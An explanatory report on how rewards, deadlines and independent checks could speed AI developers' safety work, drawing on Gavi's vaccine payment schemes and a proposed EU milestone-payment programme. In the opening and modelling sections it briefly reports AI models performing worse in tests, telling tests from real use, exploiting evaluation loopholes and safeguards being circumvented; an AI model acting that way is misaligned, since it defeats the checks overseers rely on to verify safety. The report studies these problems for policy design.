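# Rewards, deadlines and independent verification for AI developers' safety commitments

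## Why safety measures come late and what rewards, deadlines and checks can change

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the same abilities could help a criminal break into a computer network or a novice make a biological weapon. Most of these companies have therefore published promises about the dangers they will test for and the protections they will add. Few of the promises carry a penalty for breaking them, and the work needed to keep them competes with the next release for staff, computing power and time. Economists have seen similar delays with vaccines, car exhausts and fuels, where firms gained less from acting than everyone else did. Governments and charities have tried to speed up such work by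 paying for results, setting legal deadlines and sending in outside inspectors.

### What a developer promises, and by when

The broadest set of promises dates from May 2024, when 16 companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

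In practice, keeping a safety commitment means doing specific work. One example is dangerous-capability testing, in which evaluators measure whether a model has a harmful skill, such as helping with a cyberattack. Another is protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model operates. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. A developer may also promise safeguards against misuse, such as a classifier (a smaller program that screens requests and answers) and monitoring of how customers use the model. Some of this work is much easier for outsiders to check than the rest. Anyone with an account can try to get past a classifier, but judging the security of weights requires access to the company's buildings, staff and networks. Safeguards also need upkeep. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an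 account of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, lists the company's warnings that people may get around its classifiers and monitoring, that these may become outdated, and that someone may disable them by accident.

A promise to act "earlier" needs a reference point, and the simplest is a calendar date. For example, companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Everyone can see when such a date has passed, but a developer can release a dangerous model the week before it.

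A deadline can instead be tied to a release, as in the Seoul promise to assess a model before deploying it. The protection is then due when the product is released, however early or late that is. Such a deadline does not cover use inside the company, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public.

A developer can also promise to have a safeguard working before a model reaches a stated capability, an arrangement known as an if-then commitment. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for something similar, with safeguards in place before superintelligent systems cross each of a series of thresholds. A capability trigger follows the danger most closely, but it fails if nobody notices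 that the model has reached the capability. Models sometimes perform worse in tests than elsewhere, and Bengio and colleagues report that they increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Developers may also run out of time. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged to investors that new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

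### Why the developer's preferred date is later than the public's

Much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who neither built nor bought the model, which economists call an externality. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The harm falls on the victims and isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

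Liability law should make developers bear some of that cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages a court would award and so careless about causing harm. The problem is proving causation, especially when harm arises from many AI systems interacting, because a victim may be unable to show which developer should pay.

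Safety knowledge poses a different problem because, once someone finds a better way to test or restrain a model, others can use the method without using it up, and the inventor can only partly stop them. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) traces the argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed in 1962 that these properties lead private firms to invest too little in research. A developer that publishes a good method for catching deceptive test results helps its rivals at its own expense. It could earn more by keeping the method secret, but then its rivals' models would go without it.

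Competition can affect safety differently across the industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that trains a language model and supplies it to several competing firms. The company may invest too little in safety because it does not collect the full value its investment creates. The firms it supplies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit because they compete with one another, so competition does not always work against safety.

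Competition pushes frontier developers mostly towards speed, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the previous quarter. In November 2026 Anthropic nevertheless postponed the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and the model's alignment with human values. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei considered the delay substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly a quarter of the six months in which a model counts as new in the prospectus's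 revenue figure, though some of the revenue will only arrive later, provided that rivals do not take advantage of the delay.

Business Standard reports that OpenAI likewise said its September pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it called for common standards so that slower companies would not lose out. Companies that want rules for their rivals have a reason to describe this disadvantage as large, and neither report gives a figure. Still, it is plausible that caution puts a company at a disadvantage, and economists have formalised this in models of racing such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

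Developers have a private reason to adopt safety measures even if left alone, because an accident would damage a company's brand and sales, as Anthropic told investors. That reason is weaker than the public's, so developers typically delay these measures.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, a June 2025 post, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage splits the task of governing frontier AI into three parts. Developers need a standard for what counts as safe and secure enough and an incentive to meet it, and everyone else needs evidence that developers meet it.

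A standard, in his sense, is a detailed statement that the parties agree on, like the limits on contaminants in food. AI has few such standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by the three companies to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Developers know the technology best, but they also gain from a standard they can easily meet.

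The lack of standards limits how anyone can pay for safety. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for effort in advance. Pull funding promises money in advance but pays it only for a stated result. It can be a milestone payment for reaching a defined level of performance, a fixed sum for each verified unit of improvement, or an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a future product. With pull funding, the sponsor does not have to predict which project will succeed and, as Market Shaping Accelerator's *Market Shaping Resources* explains, pays nothing if the target goes unmet. However, innovators carry the risk of failure and must finance the work until they are paid, which shuts out those without investors willing to wait.

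A prize for a specified result also needs a precise target. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is specific enough for a grant, with a universal vaccine at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus, which is specific enough for a prize. A vague target lets the funder claim that the winner fell short and keep the money. Innovators foresee this and put in less effort. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a policymaker can state without being able to describe a verifiably safe system. In that situation they rule out milestone payments and advance market commitments, and favour research contracts or actively managed research programmes. If the funder cannot tell which teams are capable, it could still offer a prize for the best competing entry.

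That seems right for "safety" as a whole, but less clearly right for a narrower measure. A funder could specify how often a classifier must stop a defined set of attacks, for example, though a developer might then tune the classifier to that set without improving it against other attacks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it for once it becomes a target.

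Deadlines, unlike rewards, work by penalizing delay. Brundage would prefer US federal fines for breaking specific standards, with some encouragement for companies that report their mistakes honestly. He says buyers, insurers and investors could also press for the same standards. How well a deadline works depends on how mature the technology is. In 2007 Congress directed US fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel. Clancy and colleagues recount that corn ethanol, made by a mature process, met its required volumes through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances and fell far short, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeatedly lowered the requirement. A frontier AI developer could probably hire an auditor by a required date, but it is much less certain that it could build a reliable test for deception by then.

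Brundage looks to three sources of evidence, which are disclosure by the company, assessment by outsiders and protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure is enough where others can repeat a test. Outside assessment ranges from "black-box" testing through the interface that customers use to an audit of training data and internal documents. Whistleblower protection lets employees safely report flagrant violations they know of, so an absence of reports is better evidence that none have occurred. Strictly defined, independent verification is a check by a body that did not build the system and does not gain from a favourable result. When a company pays its own auditor, the first condition is easier to meet than the second.

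Sometimes evidence has to come before a standard. *building technology to drive ai governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane before infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. The EU then required satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports.

### When acting a month earlier pays

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. A developer can put a safeguard in place now or a month later. Acting now costs *c*, including any sales lost if the work delays the product, and brings a market gain *m*, perhaps from customers who want a safer product. A funder pays a reward *R* to any developer that passes a check. The developer passes with probability *q* if it has the safeguard and *f* if it does not. Acting late raises its chance of paying a penalty *F* by *p*.

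If it acts now, the developer expects *m* + *qR* − *c*. If it waits, it expects *fR* − *pF*. Acting now is at least as good when

*m* + (*q* − *f*)*R* + *pF* ≥ *c*.

If *m* = 50, *R* = 100, *q* = 0.9, *f* = 0, *F* = 300, *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 200, with the sums in millions of dollars, the left side is 50 + 90 + 60 = 200. This equals *c*, so the developer just breaks even. Without the reward and the penalty, the left side would be only 50, and the developer would wait.

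This calculation leaves out *E*, the harm that the safeguard would spare other people. The public would want the developer to act now whenever *m* + *E* is at least *c*, which here means whenever *E* is at least 150. Even that threshold is too high if part of *c* is business that moves to a rival, since those customers still get a model. The reward and the penalty stand in for *E* in the developer's calculation.

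Now suppose that the check gets worse at telling a protected model from an unprotected one.

| Chance of passing without the safeguard (*f*) | Left side when *R* = 100 | Reward needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 110 | no reward is enough |

At *f* = 0.4, the left side falls to 160 million dollars and the developer waits. The funder could offset this by raising the reward from 100 million dollars to 180 million. At *f* = 0.8, the reward would have to be 900 million, and at 0.9 the developer is as likely to collect it without the safeguard as with it. A check that passes everyone removes the reward's incentive, however large the reward, leaving only the market gain and the penalty. The penalty also depends on verification. If nobody can establish that the developer was late, *p* falls to zero and the left side loses another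 60 million. A check that fails good safeguards also weakens the incentive. Even with *f* at zero, if *q* drops to 0.6, the left side is only 170 million.

There is good reason to think *f* is well above zero for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that red teams (testers who act as attackers) frequently miss flaws when they have limited access or resources. How much a funder must offer therefore depends partly on how much access the developer gives the checkers.

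## How vaccine funders paid for verified results

Foreign-aid donors have tended to pay for things like textbooks because it is much easier to confirm that a ministry bought them than to find out whether more children finished primary school. In *Payments for Progress*, Barder and Birdsall (2006) proposed paying for the result instead. A group of donors would promise a fixed sum for each unit of progress towards a goal such as vaccination or school completion. The government of a poor country would submit an independently audited statement of its progress and collect the money. It could choose its own policies and suppliers, and it would keep any money left over.

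### Cash on Delivery aid

Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff (2010), in *Cash on Delivery*, turned the proposal into a contract with five features. The funder pays for an outcome, preferably one that rises in small steps, so that it can pay in proportion to progress. The recipient chooses the method and may spend the payment on anything. A third party, paid by the funder, gathers its own information to verify the progress. The contract, the progress and the payments are all public, which helps citizens judge their own government. The money is additional to other aid, so existing programmes continue.

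Birdsall and colleagues use primary schooling as their worked example. The funder pays $20 for each pupil who reaches the final year and sits an approved exam, up to the number enrolled in the base year, and $200 for each pupil beyond that number. A country that starts with 100,000 pupils and reaches 110,000 would receive $2 million for the first 100,000 and $2 million for the other 10,000. The pupils' scores don't affect the payment, because Birdsall and colleagues wanted to limit the temptation to misreport, a recurring problem wherever a lot of money depends on a test. Leaving scores out of the payment is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, since they are the measure that schools could most easily distort. The government still has to publish the scores so that parents can see whether schools are rushing children through.

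Such a contract will sometimes pay for progress that would have happened anyway. The Center for Global Development, the think tank behind the idea, accepts these windfalls in its question-and-answer list *Cash on Delivery Aid*, arguing that working out who caused what would be intrusive and expensive. It considers inflated reports a more serious problem. Where a country's records are unreliable, the funder could base payments on the verifier's own findings, probably from a sample survey. To protect recipients, the think tank suggests that funders put about two years of expected payments in escrow.

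*Where have we got to on 'results-based aid', 'cash on delivery' etc?* (Green, 2015) describes a review by William Savedoff and Rita Perakis, who found only four programmes that paid governments for outcomes. In three of them, the payments seemed to work only by getting decision-makers to think more about results. The programmes also published too little information for citizens to use in holding anyone to account.

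One of the four belonged to Gavi, an alliance of governments, charities and international agencies that funds vaccination in low-income countries. In 2000, before Barder and Birdsall wrote their paper, Gavi began offering governments a reward for each additional child vaccinated. In 2009 it also launched an advance market commitment, which paid manufacturers for supplying a new vaccine. Gavi had far more trouble verifying how many children had been vaccinated than how many doses had been supplied.

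### A guaranteed market for pneumococcal vaccine

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine already existed for the strains common in rich countries, and vaccines for the strains common in poor ones were in late-stage trials.

Economists worried that manufacturers would not build enough factory capacity to supply poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain this as a hold-up problem. A manufacturer has to pay for its factory before it negotiates a price. Once the factory is built, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of running it, and the manufacturer never recovers the cost of building it. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none. All three had sat on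 the expert group that helped design Gavi's commitment, so they had a stake in the scheme they were assessing.

Five governments pledged $1.45 billion in advance and the Gates Foundation pledged $50 million, according to an August 2026 post by the Center for Global Development. The offer was open to any manufacturer whose pneumococcal vaccine met the technical requirements and suited low-income countries. The manufacturer got a ten-year supply contract and had to charge no more than $3.50 a dose. It also received a top-up from the $1.5 billion fund on its initial sales, then had to keep supplying at the capped price alone. Each of the 73 countries covered had to be reaching 70 percent of children with an older vaccine before it could order the new one.

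Donors expected poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a manufacturer that committed to supply *X* million doses a year secured *X*/200 of the fund. In the first tender, in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year and so secured 30/200 of the $1.5 billion fund, or $225 million. Each would supply 300 million doses over ten years, so the subsidy would average 75 cents a dose, the same figure that Kremer and colleagues use in their calculations. The following example shows how this would work for a batch of one million doses at the original price.

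| | Per dose | One million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Capped price | $3.50 | $3,500,000 |
| Average top-up from the fund | $0.75 | $750,000 |
| **Manufacturer receives** | **$4.25** | **$4,250,000** |
| Vaccinating country's contribution | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| **Left for Gavi and its donors** | **$4.05** | **$4,050,000** |

Each child needs three doses, so the batch would protect about 333,000 children. Kremer and colleagues assume that distribution costs another dollar a dose, which brings the donors' cost to about $15 a child. Since the top-up applied only to initial purchases, an early batch would have earned more than $750,000 in top-up payments and a late batch none.

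Gavi's rule limited what a supplier could earn from the fund according to its capacity. A factory making 10 million doses a year could earn at most $75 million, while one making 20 million could earn up to $150 million. This fixes a flaw in the more obvious design of paying a top-up on every dose until the fund runs out. Under that design, a lone supplier with a small factory could collect the whole fund, and a bigger factory would only bring the money in sooner.

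By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 countries, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half of the target children in the eligible countries were getting the full course. The share would have been higher if India, which has by far the most children, had started before 2017 and in more than five states. The price fell to $2.90 from the first two suppliers and then to $2.00 from the Serum Institute of India in June 2020. That was the eighth supply agreement and the first with a manufacturer from a developing country, according to *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2020). The commitment ended when donors moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed, according to *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes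 after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020). By then GSK and Pfizer had received more than $1 billion in subsidies.

### How much the commitment added

Supporters of the scheme often cite estimates that the vaccine immunised 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. The donors' commitment deserves credit only for the part of this that would not have happened without it, and GSK and Pfizer had already done some of the work when the donors made their pledge.

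Economists first proposed advance market commitments for products that did not yet exist, such as a malaria vaccine. Kremer and colleagues call these products technologically distant and contrast them with close ones, like the pneumococcal vaccine. The funder of a distant product needs to stimulate research and may know little about whether the technology can work. Published trials have largely answered that question for a close product, and the funder mainly needs someone to build production capacity but doesn't know the manufacturer's costs.

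A distant product is also harder to specify. A developer might meet every technical requirement with a vaccine that nobody wants by the time it arrives, for example because genetic modification has already wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Asking each country to pay a small share protects the donor, because countries won't order a useless vaccine even at 20 cents. Rewarding several suppliers of a close product means they can compete on price and cover for one another's breakdowns, but with a distant product, keeping money back for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. Using a formal model, Kremer, Levin and Snyder found in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2022) that the best design differs markedly with the stage of development.

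They suspect that distant targets would bring larger benefits overall, but politics favours close ones. A company with a nearly finished product has good reason to lobby for a commitment, and a politician may not want to spend effort on a vaccine that arrives after leaving office. In carbon removal, funders did choose a less mature technology. Frontier, a commitment led by the payments company Stripe, began in 2022 with $925 million, according to Pinsent's *How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), and had grown to $1.8 billion by August 2026. Before Frontier, buyers had spent a total of only about $30 million on carbon removal.

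The commitment is very unlikely to have caused the research behind the first two pneumococcal vaccines. The Serum Institute's vaccine came later and may have been encouraged by the money reserved for new entrants, but it also received substantial push funding. The case for the commitment therefore has to rest mostly on whether it made vaccines available sooner and in larger quantities.

Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine, which Gavi bought under an advance commitment, with the rotavirus vaccine, which it bought over a similar period without one. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that if it had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have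 received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

This evidence is suggestive, but it compares only two vaccines, and governments may have had other reasons to want one sooner than the other. Kremer and colleagues explain why they excluded five other vaccination programmes (three involved old vaccines, for instance) and acknowledge that they lack a valid counterfactual. In the second outside evaluation that Gavi published, the evaluators credited the commitment with speeding up uptake, but thought that demand might well have been high without it because the disease was so common. Even so, Kremer and colleagues argue that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it brought vaccination forward, because a year of healthy life cost only $83 at the programme's initial prices.

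The supply record is worse. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points to shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children born without access to it. Pfizer and GSK had expanded capacity only as far as their contracts required, and the contracts relied on forecasts that turned out too low. Kremer and colleagues agree that demand sometimes exceeded Gavi's tenders and think that issuing them faster might have helped, though they add that rotavirus vaccine was in even shorter supply. Both accounts fit the scheme's design, which rewarded contracted capacity. The companies delivered about what they had contracted for, so children went without the vaccine when Gavi contracted for too little.

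Critics also objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that what mattered was the lowest price at which the companies would take part, which nobody outside them knew. They then ask how sure a donor would have to be before offering $2.00 instead. The lower price saves $1.50 a dose. Suppose that the donor could use the savings to buy a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the average income per person in the eligible countries. The $1.50 then buys about 0.0009 of a year. If the companies refuse, the donor loses the 0.063 of a year that each dose provides and gets back the $3.55 that the dose would have cost, including the top-up and distribution, which buys about 0.002 of a year elsewhere. The highest acceptable risk of refusal is therefore

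1.50*h* / (0.063 − 3.55*h*),

where *h* is the amount of healthy life that a dollar buys elsewhere. With *h* at 1/1,638, the answer is 1.5 percent. A donor who saw even a one-in-fifty chance that the companies would walk away should have paid the higher price. The result depends heavily on what else the money could do, since a donor who could buy a healthy year for $150 could tolerate a 25 percent risk. Kremer and colleagues also concede that both companies kept supplying at $2.90, so at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start.

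### Twenty dollars for each additional child

Gavi paid governments for progress in vaccination. *The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems*, by Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues, describes the two phases of the scheme. For the first two years, Gavi gave a country money to invest in its vaccination services. From the third year, it paid $20 for each additional infant, compared with the baseline, who had received a third dose of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Health workers counted the infants at the clinic and sent the totals through district offices to the capital, and the government reported the national figure.

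Gavi required an audit of the reports by independent companies chosen through open tender. In each country, two consultants spent two weeks working with two members of the country's vaccination staff. They picked four districts at random and then six clinics in each, recounted the vaccinations in the clinics' own records, and compared the result with what the clinics had reported to the district. If they could trace at least 80 percent of the reported vaccinations, the country passed and received its reward. A country that failed had to draw up a plan to improve its reporting and could try again two years later.

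Between 2002 and 2005, auditors visited 41 countries and failed 21 of them, often finding that records were missing or that clinic and district figures didn't match. Six of those countries had a second audit and all six scored higher, but in five the margin of error was wide enough that accuracy may not have changed. Two of the people who reported these results worked for Gavi and the WHO, and the others had worked for the consortiums that did the audits.

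The audit could show whether a country's records were consistent, but it did not estimate how many children were vaccinated. An injection that a nurse recorded but never gave would have passed. The 80 percent threshold also allowed large overpayments, because Gavi paid for the increase in vaccinated children and not the total. A country might correctly count 1 million vaccinated infants in its base year and later report 1.25 million, when its clinics had vaccinated and recorded only 1 million. The auditors would trace 80 percent of the reported number, the country would pass, and Gavi would owe it $5 million for an increase that never happened. If the country had exaggerated its base year in the same proportion, it would have reported 1.25 million infants both times, and Gavi would owe it nothing. The risk of overpayment is greatest when exaggeration begins after the base year, which is when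 the money gives people a reason to exaggerate.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2008) used household surveys to estimate vaccination rates in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006 and compared the estimates with official figures. In the 51 countries that received Gavi's payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, Gavi should have paid about $150 million based on that estimate. It had paid $290 million, or about $39 for each additional child.

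The gap between official reports and surveys varied widely by country. A press release about the study, University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), lists six countries that overstated their gains fourfold, ten more that overstated them by more than double, and eight that underreported. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100 percent, while surveys put it nearer 50. Stephen Lim said his team did not know the reason, but suggested incomplete record-keeping or pressure on health workers to meet targets. After allowing for differences between countries and years, Lim and colleagues found that the gap grew significantly when Gavi's payments were in place, which poor records alone would not explain.

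### Gavi's defence and the changes it made

Gavi suspended the payments while a team of outside experts investigated. It also defended its board's decision to use governments' own figures. The board had chosen them because it wanted to strengthen national records instead of building a parallel system, and because a reward scheme needs timely data. Gavi argued that surveys had weaknesses too, since they might depend on mothers remembering which vaccinations a child had received and when.

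A few months later, Gavi published its own recalculation, *Immunisation services support ISS update*, which puts the possible overpayment at $30 million to $40 million across eight countries. According to Gavi, Lim and colleagues had counted two countries that never received a reward, ignored the uncertainty in their model, and combined the initial investment grants with the rewards. The published numbers give the last point some support, because 13.9 million children at $20 each comes to $278 million, not $290 million. But correcting for this removes only $12 million of the disputed $140 million.

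The two estimates of overpayment differ mostly because they checked governments' reports against different data. Gavi used estimates by the WHO and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Those estimates draw on several kinds of evidence, including the same government reports, so an inflated report could raise the estimate used to check it. The surveys that Lim and colleagues used are more independent, though probably less precise. Surveys will undercount vaccinations if mothers forget them, but this would explain the pattern that Lim and colleagues found only if forgetting got worse just as Gavi started paying. The true overpayment may lie between the two estimates, and even Gavi's figure is more than a tenth of what it had paid out.

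The experts recommended keeping the scheme and calculating future rewards from the WHO and UNICEF estimates, based partly on the share of children vaccinated and not just the number. Gavi resumed payments to all but seven countries in March 2009, according to its *Update on immunisation services support ISS*. It stressed that it had followed the rules in making the earlier payments and had found no misuse of funds. Development Today's *GAVI unfreezes payments. Key criticism remains unanswered* (2009) reports that Lim and colleagues complained that Gavi had not addressed their main finding.

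Later research has mostly supported them on over-reporting, though it found a smaller effect on the overall figures. Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman of the Center for Global Development estimated that the reward led to a 5 percent overestimate of coverage across 41 African countries. An error of that size in the total can be a large part of a year's increase. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys to avoid the problem of inflated reports, and estimates that actual coverage with the combined vaccine rose by about 8 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's support, with a range of roughly 2 to 14. That figure reflects everything Gavi did there, so it doesn't show how much the $20 contributed.

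By 2014 the original reward scheme had ended, and Gavi had tightened the rules for its successor. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston 2014) reports that countries now had to hold two household surveys every five years and have their records independently assessed. If two estimates of coverage differed by more than 5 percent, the government had to explain why. Fourteen years after the first offer, Gavi was asking for something close to the independent measurement in Birdsall and colleagues' contract.

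### Why vaccines suited payment by result

Both programmes paid for something countable, but different parties did the counting. Under the pneumococcal commitment, a manufacturer earned money when UNICEF bought doses for a country that wanted them and was paying part of the price. A buyer has good reason to notice a missing shipment. Under the reward scheme, the government that collected the $20 also reported how many children had been vaccinated, and the children's families had no part in the transaction. Delivered doses are a poorer measure of health than vaccinated children, so Gavi got its more reliable count partly by paying for something further from its goal.

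The product also had a known specification. By 2007 researchers knew which strains the vaccine had to cover, and clinical trials could establish whether it worked. A manufacturer could tell before it built a factory whether its vaccine was likely to qualify, which made the donors' promise valuable to its investors. Funders who want to pay for AI safety would have to write much of the specification themselves. The proposal for an EU programme of milestone payments includes an attempt at this.

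Finally, the donors could compare their price with what others were already paying for similar vaccines. In early 2020, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more for a dose of pneumococcal vaccine, and the US public health agency was paying $137. Gavi could still have overpaid at $3.50, but it was clearly getting a large discount. It also had a procurement agency and dozens of governments ready to take delivery. Safety in an AI model has no comparable market price, so a funder would first have to estimate what an improvement is worth.

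## A proposed EU programme of milestone payments for safe generative AI

In December 2024 three researchers at ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed that the EU pay developers of generative AI (models that produce text, images or sound) fixed sums for reaching safety milestones. Their paper *Safe AI Made in the EU*, by Rehse and Valet (2024) with Johannes Walter, suggested how the EU might specify safety and set a price for it.

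Rehse and Valet base their proposal on the externality that delays safety work in general, and their examples include disinformation and small errors that hospitals and courts repeat on a large scale. Governments can respond with bans, taxes or rewards, and Rehse and Valet count liability law as a tax because it makes unsafe products more expensive to sell. They argue that the EU had plenty of bans and taxes but no reward aimed at safety. Its AI Factories offered computing power and data for AI in general, and its Large AI Grand Challenge funded no start-up that set out to make fundamental progress on safety.

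It is uncertain whether the EU has since taken up the plan. Rehse and Valet left open which body would run it, though they thought the European Innovation Council might be suitable.

### Milestones, tests and an expert board

The EU would publish a series of milestones, each combining a level of safety with a level of general performance. The first developer whose model reached a milestone would collect the reward, and the others could compete for the next one, which would pay more. Any company, university or other institution could enter and use any technique. The EU might also require entrants to be based in Europe or to release their models openly, but Rehse and Valet warn against extra goals that would weaken the incentive.

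Developers raised billions of dollars by showing investors that adding data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improves performance fairly predictably. Rehse and Valet chose a series of milestone payments over a single prize because they hope the payments will lead developers to an equally predictable way of improving safety. They believe that fine-tuning and filters can't fully make up for the weaknesses of current models, so the programme would be paying for breakthroughs. Clancy and colleagues advise against milestone payments in this situation, where the funder cannot describe a verifiably safe system. Rehse and Valet avoid part of the problem by measuring something narrower, such as how often a model is factually correct when a user demands accuracy.

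The programme includes a performance requirement because a model that generates nothing would be safe but useless. To measure safety, challengers would try to make the model misbehave and validators would judge how far they had succeeded. Rehse and Valet expect the combined result to be hard to game because the testers would use different methods. In an earlier ZEW proposal on such testing, Valet complained that developers' own tests often lack clear goals, so nobody can tell when a model has been tested enough. A board of experts would advise on the milestones, the measures and the size of the rewards.

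### How the EU would set the reward

The EU would first announce that it intended to commit a large sum. Developers would then have to preregister to be eligible for the next milestone's reward. Organisers would ask a random subset of the preregistered developers what is the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first.

Developers have a reason to exaggerate the minimum reward they need. To discourage this, Rehse and Valet borrow a method from *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, for surveys whose answers nobody can verify. The method ties each answer to a second choice that has real consequences. In the EU's survey, each developer would also state how much it would pay for advanced computing chips. The organisers would then offer it chips at the price named by another developer that stated a similar minimum reward. Rehse and Valet assume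 that a developer with a costlier plan needs a larger reward and also values chips more.

Suppose the survey allows three answers, €60 million, €90 million and €150 million. Developers that give these answers honestly value a chip at €20,000, €25,000 and €35,000 respectively. One developer has a true minimum of €90 million, so a chip is worth €25,000 to it. It must buy 1,000 chips at a price that depends on its answer.

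| Minimum reward it states | Price of a chip | Gain or loss on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| €60 million | €20,000 | €5 million gain |
| €90 million (true) | €25,000 | None |
| €150 million | €35,000 | €10 million loss |

Exaggerating costs the developer €10 million only if it has to buy the chips. If it could refuse them, it would lose nothing, so Rehse and Valet have good reason to prefer a compulsory purchase. But they also want developers to answer accurately, and these terms let a developer get cheap chips by understating its minimum. Wanting a larger reward discourages understatement, but nothing guarantees that the two incentives will balance.

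The organisers could fix this by adapting the original method. Cvitanić and colleagues give each respondent the result of a choice made by someone who gave the same answer, so the organisers could treat the other developer's figure as a bid. They would draw a price at random, and the developer would buy at that price only if it was below the bid. If every price from €10,000 to €40,000 is equally likely, the developer expects to gain €3.75 million by answering honestly, about €3.3 million by understating and about €2.1 million by exaggerating. Understating makes it miss chips worth buying, while exaggerating makes it buy some for more than they are worth. Honesty earns it less than €2 million more than exaggeration, which is little deterrent if exaggerating could raise the reward by tens of millions. Cvitanić and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that respondents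 care only about what the survey pays them.

Their method also requires fewer possible answers than respondents, so developers could not name any sum they liked. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the EU would have to give them a few broad ranges to choose from.

Once it had the answers, the EU would choose a reward. At €60 million, only the developers with the lowest minimum reward would compete, and at €150 million all would. Rehse and Valet leave the decision to judgement and the available budget. If in doubt, they would set the reward high, because they consider underinvestment in safety the worse mistake.

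A developer's honest minimum is well above the cost of its work, since it has to allow for losing. If three equally capable developers each spend €30 million and the EU pays only the first, each has a one-in-three chance of collecting the reward *R*. Taking part is worthwhile when

*R*/3 − 30 ≥ 0,

so the reward must be at least €90 million. A fourth equal entrant would raise that to €120 million. If the reward stayed at €90 million, each of the four would expect to lose €7.5 million. A developer therefore has to guess how many rivals will enter before it can state its minimum, and the number of rivals depends on a reward that the EU hasn't set yet.

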